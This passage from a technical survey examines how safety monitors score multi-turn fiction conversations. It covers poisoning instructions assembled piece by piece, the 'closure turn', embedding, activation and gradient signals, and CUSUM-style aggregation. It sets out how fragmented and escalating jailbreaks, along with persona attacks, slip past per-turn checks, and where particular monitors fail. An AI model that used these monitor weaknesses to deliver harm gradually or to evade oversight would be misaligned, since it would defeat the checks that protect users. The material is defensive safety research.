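**Instructions can be assembled piece by piece**, as in the Ines story. Checking the latest reply turns up only a page of colours, and a list of characters and ages contains nothing relevant. The violation is in the combination, so the monitor has to assess what a reader could do with all the pieces together.

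The writer's purpose alone does not determine the label. OpenAI tells its models to decline prohibited help even when the user's goal is permissible, and to suggest other ways to reach that goal. A novelist may want a convincing pharmacist, but a working poisoning procedure is still prohibited, even if the novelist will never use it. A scene in which Ines is convincing without being accurate would be fine.

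A user in distress may speak through a character. For example, a user writing about a lighthouse keeper mentions at turn 5, outside the story, that they have just lost their job. By turn 20 the keeper has lost his own job and given away his dog, and the user asks for the keeper's farewell letter to his sister. The reply is tender and contains no method of self-harm. A good check of the reply would correctly find no violation, since such letters are common in novels.

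The concern is about the person writing. The conversation history adds two pieces of evidence: the keeper's life resembles the user's, and the user may have shifted from "he" to "I" in their messages. Both are weak evidence, because authors often draw on their own lives.

Tests of companion apps suggest that indirect distress is easy to miss. In Juneja and Lomidze's tests, Replika gave no harmful replies about active suicidal thoughts but many about compensating for eating, possibly because its safeguard responds to explicit statements of suicidal intent. If so, a user who speaks only as the lighthouse keeper could unintentionally avoid triggering it. The tests don't measure this directly, because the simulated users mostly spoke as themselves.

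Looking for dark content is no substitute for looking for distress, since the least distressed participants in the study by Deng and colleagues had the highest share of flagged messages. Annotators should label distress separately from violations. If they marked the lighthouse story as a violation, a monitor trained on their labels would learn to flag sad fiction.

### The closure turn

When a story assembles instructions piece by piece, it isn't obvious which turn crosses the line. Turn 6 of the Ines story was harmless when the model wrote it and became part of a procedure only because of what came later. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) define the crossing point, here called the *closure turn*, as the first turn at which delivering the reply would complete the harm.

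Their definition assumes a monitor that reads each reply before the user sees it, as their own monitor, TurnGate, does. Let $q_t$ be the user's message at turn $t$, let $\tilde{r}_t$ be the reply that the model has drafted, and let $r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}$ be the replies already delivered. The monitor sees

$$x_t = (q_1, r_1, \dots, q_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, q_t, \tilde{r}_t).$$

Let $g$ be a harmful objective, such as poisoning someone. The function $\mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g)$ equals 1 if the information in $x_t$ is enough for a capable person to achieve $g$, and 0 otherwise. For a conversation $\tau$ of at most $T$ turns, the closure turn is

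$$t^*(\tau, g) = \min\bigl(\{t \in \{1, \dots, T\} : \mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\} \cup \{\infty\}\bigr).$$

The infinity sign covers conversations that never reach that point.

In the Ines story, the reader knows after turn 6 what the jars hold, and after turn 8 which of their contents are dangerous. The amounts and times are still missing, so $\mathrm{Suff}$ is 0. The notebook page supplies them at turn 10, so $t^* = 10$. A monitor that blocks the reply at turn 10 is on time, but by turn 11 the user already has the procedure. The invented conversation score in the opening example passed its threshold at turn 8. A monitor that blocked there would have been two turns early, and the writer would have lost the scene in which the nephew begs Ines to stop.

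The closure turn depends on the model's replies as well as the user's requests. Suppose the user sends the same ten messages, but at turn 10 the model writes a page with every figure blurred by damp. The scene works just as well, $\mathrm{Suff}$ stays at 0, and there is no closure turn. A monitor that reads only the user's messages can't distinguish these two conversations. Shen and colleagues conclude that such a monitor must either refuse too often or let some completed harm through.

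A failed attempt at steering also has $t^* = \infty$, like an innocent story, because this definition counts only delivered harm. For this kind of violation, that settles the ambiguity Hu and colleagues found in jailbreak datasets, some of which count a mere attempt as positive. A service that also acts on attempts needs the separate label for conduct.

Annotators would still have to make several decisions before applying the definition to fiction, including who counts as the "capable person". A toxicologist might be able to act on turn 8 alone, while someone with no training might need more than turn 10 provides. The labelling guide should describe the assumed reader, for example an adult with a school education and an internet connection.

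A harder problem is that a monitor in real use is not given the objective $g$. Shen and colleagues knew $g$ because they built their harmful conversations by giving an attacking program an objective in chemistry or cybersecurity and letting it ask questions until an evaluator judged the answers sufficient. A monitor for fiction would have to infer the objective or check each story against a list of dangerous objectives. Such a list could cover poisons, explosives and malware reasonably well, but it would have gaps.

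The definition also counts what the user already knew. If a novelist who trained as a toxicologist pastes in a complete procedure at turn 1 and asks for help with the dialogue around it, $\mathrm{Suff}$ equals 1 immediately, whatever the model replies. A developer who cares about what the model contributes could add a condition. Let $u_t = (q_1, \dots, q_t)$ be the user's messages alone. The modified closure turn is then the first $t$ at which

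$$\mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Suff}(u_t, g) = 0.$$

The novelist's conversation would no longer have a closure turn, provided the pasted procedure was complete. If the model corrected an error in it, the model would have supplied the missing piece and the condition would be met. This version is similar to OpenAI's exception for transforming restricted text that the user supplied.

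The closure turn is less useful for the other three cases. When the drug cook recites a whole recipe, the closure turn is the turn that contains the recipe, and an ordinary output check would find that turn without using the formula.

In the family saga, the forbidden scene is itself the harm, and the reader isn't gathering information for a later act. One could call turn 60 the closure turn because it is the first violation, but sufficiency would play no part in that choice. Once a reader has a poisoning procedure, later turns can't take it back, so $\mathrm{Suff}$ stays at 1. A saga, however, can break the rule at turn 60, return to permitted scenes at turn 61 and break the rule again at turn 75. Each passage therefore needs its own label, because a single crossing point would record only the first violation.

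The lighthouse story may have no closure turn. None of the model's replies completes a harm, and the evidence of distress is mostly in the user's messages. A monitor that waited for a closure turn would never act, even though the user may have needed a different kind of reply since turn 5.

### Would the passage have been accepted as the first request?

A simpler rule is to ignore the conversation history. The annotator or monitor judges the latest passage as if the user had asked for it at the start of a new conversation, and treats it as unacceptable if the content rules would have prohibited it there.

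The rule works well against gradual escalation. In the war story that grows bloodier for thirty turns, each scene is only slightly worse than the one before, so comparing the two never raises alarm. The first-request test compares the last scene with a fixed standard instead. It also takes little compute, because an ordinary classifier can apply it by reading one passage.

Content must count as "accepted" only if the written rule allows it. On the character platforms that Wei, Zhang and Tyson tested, most answers to opening questions were unsafe. If a platform like those used its own model's first replies as the standard, most of the content it meant to stop would pass the test.

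The table applies the test to five passages, assuming a service for adults that allows romance and follows rules like OpenAI's. The second column gives the likely verdict on the passage alone. The third gives the verdict on a first request for the passage that also states the relevant facts from the story.

| Passage | Bare first request | First request with the facts stated | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
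| The drug cook's full recipe | Refuse | Refuse | Violation |
| The scene with the character who was fifteen at turn 4 | Accept | Refuse | Violation |
| Ines's notebook page | Accept | Refuse | Violation |
| The field-hospital amputation | Perhaps refuse | Accept | Permitted |
| The lighthouse keeper's letter | Accept | Accept | Permitted, but the user may need help |

Because the bare test leaves out the history, it misses two violations and may stop a permitted scene. Its result also depends on how the annotator words the imaginary request. OpenAI wants its models to refuse someone who asks how to get away with shoplifting, but to help a shopkeeper who asks which methods to look out for. A scene in which a veteran thief shows a novice three methods could pass or fail, depending on which of those requests the annotator has in mind.

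Stating the facts in the request corrects the errors in the table. For the saga, the request would have to include the character's age. For the notebook page, it would have to replace the colours with the substances they stand for and include what Ines explained at turn 8. For the amputation, it would mention the war and the hospital. The expanded request should leave out guesses about motive, because a summary that began "the user has spent ten turns planning a poisoning" would make the benign twin, where the landlord dies offstage, sound as bad as the original.

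Whoever writes the summary has to know which facts to include. A character's age is easy to recognise as important, but the meaning of the coloured jars is easy to miss, and a summariser that left it out would make the request look like one for harmless dyer's notes. Detecting assembled instructions therefore depends mostly on writing a good summary. The expanded test gives a human annotator a clear way to label a story after reading all of it, but a monitor running during the conversation would still need a way to notice that the jars matter.

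Annotators could record answers to both versions of the test for every conversation. Where the answers differ, a check on the latest passage alone is likely to be wrong, and the earlier turns provide information that it lacks. Those conversations are the most informative for testing a monitor that reads the whole story.

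## Signals that can be tracked from turn to turn

A monitor that follows a story as the user writes it needs something to measure at every turn, which researchers call a *signal*. Some signals come from the text alone, and others from the numbers a model computes as it writes. Nearly all tests so far have used ordinary chats, jailbreaks or privacy attacks, so predicting how a signal will behave in fiction often means working through its formula.

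### Distance from the opening

Mishra and colleagues compute three signals from the text of a conversation. One of them measures how far the conversation has moved from its starting point. It relies on *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. At the start, the monitor embeds the user's stated aim as a vector $\mathbf{e}_0$. At turn $t$ it embeds a summary of the conversation as $\mathbf{e}_t$. The signal is one minus their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle $\theta_t$ between the two vectors:

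$$S_1(t) = 1 - \cos\theta_t$$

The result is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles (roughly what unrelated texts give) and 2 when they are opposite. Mishra and colleagues include it to catch intent drift, but they consider it too weak to trigger an intervention by itself.

In fiction, distance from the opening request mostly measures how far the plot has moved. Suppose that by turn 10 the Ines story is still about a pharmacist, her jars and a planned murder in a harbour town. Its similarity to the opening request for a mystery is 0.70, so its distance is 0.30. In the benign twin, the landlord dies offstage, an inspector arrives from the capital and the story moves to a courtroom. Its similarity is 0.55 and its distance 0.45, so the permitted story looks more suspicious. These numbers are invented, but real stories can produce the same problem because plots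 are supposed to move away from their openings, and someone who wants a working procedure may do better to stay in one scene and keep asking for detail.

Moving the starting point forward, say to the beginning of each chapter, would stop the distance from growing with the plot, but it would also hide slow escalation, such as a war story that gets steadily bloodier.

Distance also tends to grow with conversation length. On a dataset called CoSafe, Mishra and colleagues' drift signal perfectly separated gradual attacks from other conversations, but so did counting user turns, because every gradual attack had three and every other conversation had one.

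### Accumulation of sensitive details

Another of the three signals tracks what the model's replies have revealed. The monitor keeps a list of entities, such as people, organisations and places, and a fixed set of attributes for each. For a person, these include name, employer, location, schedule and contact details. Each attribute has a weight, from 0.05 for public information to 0.35 for the most restricted. For entity $k$, let $w_k$ be the total weight of the attributes revealed so far, $w_k^{\max}$ the total possible and $a_k$ the share of attributes revealed. With the exponent that Mishra and colleagues use in their illustrations, the signal is

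$$S_2(t) = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, a_k^2}{\sum_k w_k^{\max}}.$$

Squaring $a_k$ makes a nearly complete profile count for much more than a few scattered facts.

This suits instructions that arrive in pieces, provided the list includes the right attributes. Suppose a monitor for fiction treated one of Ines's jars as an entity with four equally weighted attributes: what it holds, why that is dangerous, how much to use and when. Turn 6 supplies one of the four, so the signal is $\frac{1}{4} \times \left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^2 \approx 0.02$. Turn 8 supplies another and raises the signal to about 0.13. The notebook page at turn 10, the closure turn, supplies the remaining two and raises it to 1. In the benign twin, the reader never learns what the jar holds, so the signal stays at 0.

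The published version would miss all of this. It uses a standard name-recognition program and patterns for things like phone numbers and passwords, and neither would identify a colour as a code for a poison. It would, however, record a character's home address and daily schedule, which would be sensitive for a real person but are usually harmless in fiction.

A large cast can also lower the signal, because the denominator includes every entity. If the monitor tracked nine more characters with the same maximum weight, and nothing sensitive had been revealed about them, the signal at turn 10 would be 0.1 instead of 1. For a story, taking the highest value for any single entity would probably work better than pooling them.

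### The trend in refusals

The remaining text signal looks for a model that is gradually giving in. Let $r_i$ be 1 if reply $i$ contains a refusal or a hedge and 0 if it doesn't. The monitor fits a straight line to the values in a recent window, by default six turns long, and reverses the sign of the slope:

$$S_3(t) = -\,\mathrm{slope}(r_{t-w}, \dots, r_t)$$

A positive value means refusals are becoming less frequent. Using the trend instead of the level accounts for differences in how often models refuse.

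Judging from the formula, the signal rises with the first compliant reply but fades if the model keeps complying. Mishra and colleagues describe a different limitation, that the length of the window is the minimum delay before the signal can raise an alarm. Suppose a model refuses six times in a row and then complies every time. Calculated over the latest six replies, the signal is 0.14 after the first compliant reply, peaks at 0.26 after the third and returns to 0 after the sixth. A model that has given in completely then looks the same as one that never had anything to refuse, unless the monitor has recorded the earlier peak.

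The signal suits behavioural conditioning but adds nothing to the Ines story, where the model never refuses.

Recognising a refusal is also harder in fiction. Mishra and colleagues detect refusals with a list of typical phrases, but characters use many of the same ones. If the nephew tells Ines "I can't help you with this," the monitor may record a refusal by the model. A phrase list would probably also miss refusals made as jokes, which characters often used to turn down sexual requests in the two-week study by Deng and colleagues.

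Mishra and colleagues compared their keyword check with Llama Guard 3 on 200 snippets. The two agreed on only 11.5% of them, no more than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa = 0.00). Chance agreement can be that low only if one method flags nearly nine in ten snippets or more while the other flags about one in ten or fewer. The comparison was also odd, since Llama Guard labels whether text is unsafe, not whether a reply refuses. It shows that the keyword check can't replace a safety classifier, but it doesn't show how well the check finds refusals.

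### The weighted sum

To get one score per turn, Mishra and colleagues put the signals on a common scale and add them. They halve the distance and pass the refusal trend through a sigmoid function $\sigma$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With their default weights, the score is

$$\mathrm{CRA}(t) = 0.35 \cdot \frac{S_1(t)}{2} + 0.45 \cdot S_2(t) + 0.20 \cdot \sigma(\kappa S_3(t)),$$

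where $\kappa$ controls how quickly the last term responds. A flat refusal trend gives $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, so it adds 0.10 to the score even in a conversation without refusals.

With the invented distances from earlier and no sensitive details recorded, the Ines story scores 0.15 at turn 10 and its benign twin scores 0.18. Both scores are well below 0.45, the suggested level for a mild warning, and the benign twin scores higher when it should score lower.

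The measured results were also poor. The first benchmark has 1,200 template-generated conversations of eight user turns, half violating and half benign counterparts. On the part held back for testing, the weighted sum had an AUROC of 0.598, and catching 90% of the violating conversations meant flagging two-thirds of the benign ones. On a later version with 2,000 conversations, more varied wording and five kinds of violation, the AUROC was 0.523, barely better than guessing. The table breaks that result down and compares it with the distance signal alone.

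| Kind of violation | Weighted sum | Distance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | 0.941 | 0.999 |
| Behavioural conditioning | 0.997 | 0.963 |
| Private facts pieced together | 0.417 | 0.204 |
| Harmful request to an established persona | 0.268 | 0.653 |
| Harmful request among long harmless turns | 0.255 | 0.792 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the permitted conversation usually scored higher. The persona row is the closest to fiction. In those conversations, the user establishes an unrestricted character and then asks it for something harmful, while the benign twins use the same character for ordinary creative requests. The weighted sum ranked the permitted conversation higher in about 73% of pairs. Distance alone did better, so adding the other signals made the ranking less accurate.

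The private facts row came out this way because the violating conversations are about invented people, while many of the benign twins are about historical figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, whose biographies contain more names for the program to recognise. A historical novel could set off the same false alarms.

Adjusting the weights raised the overall AUROC to 0.784, but only by giving 95% of the weight to the refusal trend and none to distance. The model's replies in this benchmark also come from templates, so a list of refusal phrases probably works better on them than it would on real dialogue.

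Mishra and colleagues also compared 750 escalating conversations with 132 ordinary ones of the same length. The AUROC was 0.083, so the ordinary conversation scored higher in more than nine pairs out of ten. They attribute this to the distance signal, which they say responds to variety of topic instead of harm. That can't be the whole explanation, because distance alone scored 0.616 in another of their tests, which used the same 750 conversations and 222 ordinary ones. The count of sensitive details seems a more likely cause, since ordinary chats contain plenty of names.

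Despite these failures, the signals may still be useful as inputs to a detector. CRA-Net, a small neural network that learns how to combine them with other features, did much better on the same benchmarks.

### Activation velocity

A monitor could measure movement toward one kind of violation instead of distance from the opening, which treats every direction alike. *NEUROFILTER* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) does this with data from inside the model to protect private records. In one test, an assistant may discuss a patient's current claim with an insurance agent but must not reveal the rest of the medical history.

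As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called an *activation*. Let $\mathbf{a}_t$ be the activation at one chosen layer after the model has read everything up to the user's message at turn $t$. The *activation velocity* is the change since the previous turn:

$$\mathbf{v}_t = \mathbf{a}_t - \mathbf{a}_{t-1}$$

Das and Fioretto train a simple linear classifier, or *probe*, to distinguish the velocities in attacks from those in permitted conversations. The probe's weights $\mathbf{w}$ define a direction, and the monitor adds up the movement along it:

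$$C_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \mathbf{v}_k \cdot \mathbf{w} = (\mathbf{a}_t - \mathbf{a}_0) \cdot \mathbf{w}$$

A two-dimensional example shows how this could help with fiction. Two stories start at $(0, 0)$, and $\mathbf{w} = (1, 0)$. A permitted thriller that ends at $(0.2, 3.0)$ has moved 3.0 from the start but scores only 0.2. A poisoning story that ends at $(1.5, 1.0)$ has moved only 1.8 but scores 1.5.

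As the right-hand side of the formula shows, the intermediate positions cancel, so the score depends only on the starting point and the current position. Despite its name, it therefore can't distinguish twenty small steps from one leap to the same position, a limit Das and Fioretto acknowledge. In a preliminary comparison, a probe trained directly on the overall displacement did about as well.

In the insurance test, the probes detected every attack within three turns, though the sample was only 80 conversations, split evenly between training and testing. On the same task, Llama Guard 4 missed 65% of the attacks and flagged all the permitted conversations. Das and Fioretto also tried attacks that divide a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions, which is closer to the Ines story. On those attacks, the probes' accuracy passed 80% after three turns and peaked above 90%.

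The direction depends heavily on what the rule forbids. The directions for the insurance task and a scheduling task were almost at right angles, although both tasks concerned privacy. A probe for harmful requests in general never exceeded 65% accuracy on the insurance prompts. A fiction service would therefore probably need separate probes for weapon instructions, sexual content involving minors and so on. Each probe would need permitted stories on the same subjects in its training data, or it might learn to recognise dark thrillers rather than prohibited content.

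The probe also measures the model's state before the reply is written. It can estimate what the user wants, but it can't predict whether Ines's notebook page will contain exact figures or figures blurred by damp, so it is more useful for judging conduct than for finding the closure turn.

### A warning from gradient signals

Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a good signal. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta and Masoudi, 2026) tests a signal based on *gradients*, which indicate how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect the probability of a given reply. The method computes the gradient for the reply "Sure" to the user's text, then scores the text by that gradient's cosine similarity to the average gradient for known unsafe requests. Sheta and Masoudi scored windows of one or more user messages and kept the highest score.

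They used the human jailbreaks from the MHJ dataset. The signal's AUROC was 0.98 against synthetic chats about subjects like cooking and travel, but fell to 0.76 against 2,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. Das and Fioretto's results might also drop on real conversations, because their permitted insurance conversations came from the same generator as the attacks.

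The gradient signal worked best on the real conversations when it was computed from single messages, and adding history made it worse. Sheta and Masoudi suggest that harmless turns dilute the trace of an unsafe one. The signal failed on gradual escalation, the case that matters most for detecting drift. On 149 successful Crescendo attacks, single messages gave an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance level, and with longer windows the attacks ranked below ordinary conversations. The signal is computed only from the user's messages, which in such attacks may stay mild until the model produces the harmful reply.

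### The probability of emotional words

A model's output probabilities carry more information than its text but less than its activations. At each step of a reply, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) describes GAUGE, a method that looks up the probabilities of words from an emotion dictionary, whether or not the model writes them. GAUGE is meant to protect children from chatbots that reinforce distress without saying anything openly toxic.

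Let $\mathbf{r}_k$ list the log-probabilities of the dictionary's words at step $k$ of a reply with $T$ steps. GAUGE averages them over the reply and compares the result with a reference profile $\boldsymbol{\lambda}$:

$$\mathbf{z} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathbf{r}_k, \qquad \mathrm{NRS} = \cos(\boldsymbol{\lambda}, \mathbf{z})$$

NRS stands for "negative risk shift". The profile $\boldsymbol{\lambda}$ comes from labelled dialogues. Harmful examples move it toward their word patterns, and safe examples move it away from theirs.

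On a dataset of conversations whose harm depends on context, GAUGE reached an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.59 for Llama Guard 3. GAUGE had the advantage of being calibrated on the dataset's training split, but it still ranked about one in three pairs of harmful and harmless conversations wrongly. In a second test, GAUGE missed 6% of 299 requests unsuitable for children, while Llama Guard missed 97%. A monitor that flagged everything would miss none of them, so this gap is hard to interpret without a false positive rate.

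Sad fiction would be difficult for GAUGE to score accurately. Park and colleagues warn that a supportive reply such as "I understand why you feel hopeless" could score as high-risk because of its vocabulary. The lighthouse keeper's farewell letter and most tragedies would have the same problem. Ines's notebook page, with its colours and measures, might score low.

The score covers one reply at a time, although Park and colleagues describe the result as a shift. A monitor could compare scores across turns, but Park and colleagues did not test that. It would still have to distinguish a plot that grows sadder from a conversation that is making the user worse.

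### Distance from the assistant persona

Chat models have a default character, the helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) call a model's movement away from this character *persona drift*. Persona drift is a change in the model's behavior and can occur with or without drift in the story.

To measure it, they had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activation for each role. The *Assistant Axis* is the difference between the assistant's average activation and the average for the roles. The position at turn $t$ is the projection of the reply's average activation onto that axis:

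$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{roles}}, \qquad p_t = \bar{\mathbf{a}}_t \cdot \mathbf{v}$$

A high value means that the model is behaving like its usual assistant.

Lu and colleagues ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns on four subjects. The models stayed mostly in their normal range when helping with writing or coding, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Individual messages that asked for a particular authorial voice or disclosed emotional distress moved the models away from the assistant persona, while requests for editing brought them back. Co-writing can involve all of these, so the average for "writing" may not predict how far a model drifts in a role-play.

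The latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from one reply to the next. The position therefore seems to depend more on the current request than on the earlier conversation. But the user's message also depends on the earlier conversation, so the two influences are hard to separate completely.

Distance from the assistant moderately predicts harmful answers. Lu and colleagues opened conversations with 2,750 combinations of role and question, then followed each with 440 harmful questions. The model's position after the opening correlated with the share of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value, which corresponds to 15–27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the rate also depended on the character. An angel and a demon were about equally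 far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

In fiction, a position far from the assistant persona mostly shows that the model is in character, so an alarm set at a fixed distance would interrupt the story whether the model was playing an angel or a demon.

The opposite error could occur when a user extracts instructions. In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, a model playing an insider-trading broker moved back toward the assistant persona as the user asked for practical explanations. It later refused a request about a fake passport in half the runs. Ines's notebook page is close to a practical how-to, so the signal might return to normal on the turn that completes the harm. A role-play that begins with a villain could also seem to get steadily safer, because *Persistent Personas?* found that models tend to slip out of assigned characters over long dialogues.

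Lu and colleagues also used the axis to restrain the models, by stopping their activations from moving too far from the assistant persona. This reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. None of those tests measured fiction writing, and the restraint may make villains less convincing.

### What each signal requires

A developer's choice depends partly on what the writing model exposes.

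| Signal | Access needed | Preparation | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, sensitive details and refusals | Text | Lists of attributes and refusal phrases | 73 ms per turn at 8 turns, 1.7 s at 128 |
| Emotional words | Output probabilities | Emotion dictionary and labelled dialogues | 2–3% more running time |
| Activation velocity | Activations | Labelled conversations for each rule | About 0.06 ms per turn |
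| Position on the Assistant Axis | Activations | Replies in many roles | No published figure |
| Unsafe gradient | Weights and gradients | Examples of unsafe requests | One backward pass per user turn |

The text signals work with any writing model, including one the service accesses through another company's interface. They take more computation as the story grows because Mishra and colleagues' program recomputes them over the whole history at each turn. Storing earlier results should avoid much of this recomputation. GAUGE requires the probability of every word in its dictionary, so an interface that returns only the few most likely next tokens would not be enough.

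Activations and gradients are normally available only to whoever runs the model. Das and Fioretto found that many of their probes were less accurate on fine-tuned versions of the original model, and they recommend retraining the probes after each round of fine-tuning. This recommendation applies to role-play platforms that fine-tune their own models.

A service that can't access its writing model's internals could run a separate open model over the transcript and read that model's activations or gradients instead. Sheta and Masoudi's main test was close to this arrangement, because the people in their conversations had been talking to other models. The test's AUROC of 0.76 on real chats is the closest available indication of how well the approach works, but the second open model they tested did little better than chance.

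When a user edits an earlier message or regenerates a reply, a monitor can recompute cumulative activation velocity from the revised story, because this signal needs only the starting and current activations. But a monitor that uses the refusal trend has to keep its own log of refused attempts.

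## Combining turn scores into one score for the conversation

A monitor can give each turn a risk score between 0 and 1, using the signals above or an ordinary safety classifier. It then needs a rule for combining these scores, $s_1, \dots, s_n$, into one score for the conversation. The simplest rules take the maximum or the average. Two others, the cumulative sum and *peak plus accumulation*, let repeated moderate scores add up, so that together they can trigger an alarm.

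### The maximum and the average

A monitor that uses the maximum turn score raises an alarm as soon as one turn passes the threshold, so it is effectively turn-level detection. False alarms also become more likely as a story grows, because each new turn could trigger one. If 1% of permitted turns scored above the threshold, independently of each other, the monitor would flag a permitted 50-turn story with probability $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%.

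The average has the opposite weakness, since harmless turns dilute a harmful one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems in Google DeepMind's tests of probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes combined the scores of tokens instead of turns, and the harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the harmful requests buried in long inputs. Probes that relied on the highest-scoring tokens missed fewer than 2%, but they flagged between 2% and 82% of the harmless long inputs, depending on the version.

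The chosen compromise takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. It missed 3% of the buried requests and flagged 1.2% of the harmless inputs. A fiction monitor could do the same with windows of a few turns, about the length of a scene. But the chosen probe missed 26% of the attacks that escalated over several turns, so windows may help less with drift than with a single prohibited passage in a long story.

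Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, points out a more basic limit of averaging. Giving later turns more weight seems sensible, because recent turns say more about where a story is heading. But suppose the weights $w_i$ are positive and $M$ is the highest turn score. Since every $s_i \leq M$,

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i} \;\leq\; \frac{\sum_i w_i M}{\sum_i w_i} = M.$$

A weighted average of the turn scores can't reach the threshold unless at least one turn does. If every turn has the same score $s$, the average is $s$ however long the conversation is.

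Averaging turn scores can't treat a conversation of forty moderately suspicious turns as stronger evidence than a conversation of four. Corll slightly overstates this problem in writing that a persistent attack scores the same as one suspicious turn in an otherwise clean conversation. The persistent attack would score higher, because the clean turns would lower the other conversation's average. A developer could also set a lower threshold for the average than for single turns.

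### The cumulative sum

The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, does become more suspicious with each such turn. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for quality control, where a small but lasting change in a process is easy to miss in any single measurement. The monitor sets an allowance $k$, roughly the score it expects from an ordinary turn, and adds up the excess:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + s_t - k), \qquad C_0 = 0.$$

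The method raises an alarm when the sum $C_t$ reaches a level $h$. With an allowance of 0.25 and an alarm level of 0.7, three turns in a row scoring 0.50 trigger an alarm, because each adds 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 to the sum. The sum can't fall below zero, so forty low-scoring turns at the start of a novel don't offset high scores in chapter six.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied CUSUM to multi-turn jailbreaks. Its detector computes a risk score $r_t$ from the internal state of a 7-billion-parameter model after each user message. It converts the scores to log-odds, $\log\frac{r_t}{1 - r_t}$, before adding them up, and the allowance is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. Log-odds stretch the ends of the scale, so a rise from 0.90 to 0.99 counts for about as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.92. A single turn with a risk score near 1 can therefore set off the alarm.

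When the sum is close to the alarm level, SafeDream also simulates a few possible next turns to see whether the conversation looks vulnerable. On the largest of three benchmarks, the full system caught 88.7% of attacks with a false positive rate of 7.9%, on average 1.11 turns before the model's first harmful reply. Without CUSUM, which filters out isolated odd turns by waiting for further evidence, the system caught more attacks (93.8%) and caught them earlier (1.49 turns ahead), but its false positive rate rose to 13.8%.

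These false positive rates may not hold for dark fiction. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o write a harmless conversation on the same topic as each attack, and regenerated any conversation with a turn that one of three safety classifiers flagged. The resulting conversations contain no turns that those classifiers flag, whereas horror stories usually do.

Engineers choose $k$ and $h$ by calculating how long the chart would run, on average, before a false alarm. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example in which an allowance $k$ of half a standard deviation and an alarm threshold $h$ of five standard deviations lead to a false alarm after 465 observations on average. Such calculations normally assume that the observations are independent. Yan and colleagues cite the standard proof that CUSUM detects a change as fast as possible for a given rate of false alarms, and that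 proof also assumes independence. Turn scores in a story aren't independent, because a frightening scene tends to last for several turns. CUSUM would respond to the scene as it would to a lasting change, and might raise an alarm before the scene ended.

### Peak plus accumulation

Corll designed a different rule for proxies, programs that sit between an application and a model and inspect every request. A proxy has to work quickly and without calling another model, so Corll's detector only looks for suspicious phrases in the user's messages. Each category of phrase has a weight, such as 0.5 for attempts to switch the model into an unrestricted mode and 0.3 for claims that someone has authorised an exception. A turn's score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, up to 1. Most ordinary turns match nothing and score 0.

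Let $m$ be the number of turns that score above 0 and $c$ the number of different categories matched. The conversation's score, limited to a maximum of 1, is

$$\max_i s_i + 0.45 \cdot \frac{m}{n} + 0.15 \cdot \max(0, c - 1) + \beta_e + \beta_r.$$

The bonus $\beta_e$ is 0.2 if the scores have risen strictly over at least the last three turns. The bonus $\beta_r$ is 0.7 if the user has sent nearly the same message at least four times in a row. Each bonus is 0 if its condition isn't met. The proxy blocks the request when the total reaches 0.7.

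In one of Corll's worked examples, all four turns of a conversation match the same category and score 0.5. The peak is 0.5, every turn matches, and there is only one category, so the total is

$$0.5 + 0.45 \cdot \frac{4}{4} + 0 = 0.95,$$

and the proxy blocks the request. Any weighted average would give 0.5 and let it through.

Despite its name, this rule uses the share of matching turns rather than accumulating scores as CUSUM does. Forty turns at 0.5 therefore also score 0.95, and harmless turns still dilute the result. A story with 36 clean turns followed by four at 0.5 scores only $0.5 + 0.45 \times 0.1 = 0.545$, whereas CUSUM with the settings above would raise an alarm at the third of those four turns.

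The bonus for repetition is a poor fit for fiction. At 0.7, the bonus alone reaches the threshold, so a writer who sends four lightly edited versions of the same instruction would be blocked whatever the scene contained. Corll exempts messages of fewer than 20 tokens, but a detailed request for a revision can easily be longer than that.

### Two stories under the four rules

In this invented example, a classifier scores two ten-turn stories. The drifting story assembles a dangerous procedure in small steps and completes it at turn 10. The horror story is frightening almost throughout but breaks no rule. CUSUM again uses an allowance of 0.25 and an alarm threshold of 0.7.

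| Turn | Drifting story | Its CUSUM | Horror story | Its CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.45 | **0.80** |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| 9 | 0.50 | **0.75** | 0.40 | 1.20 |
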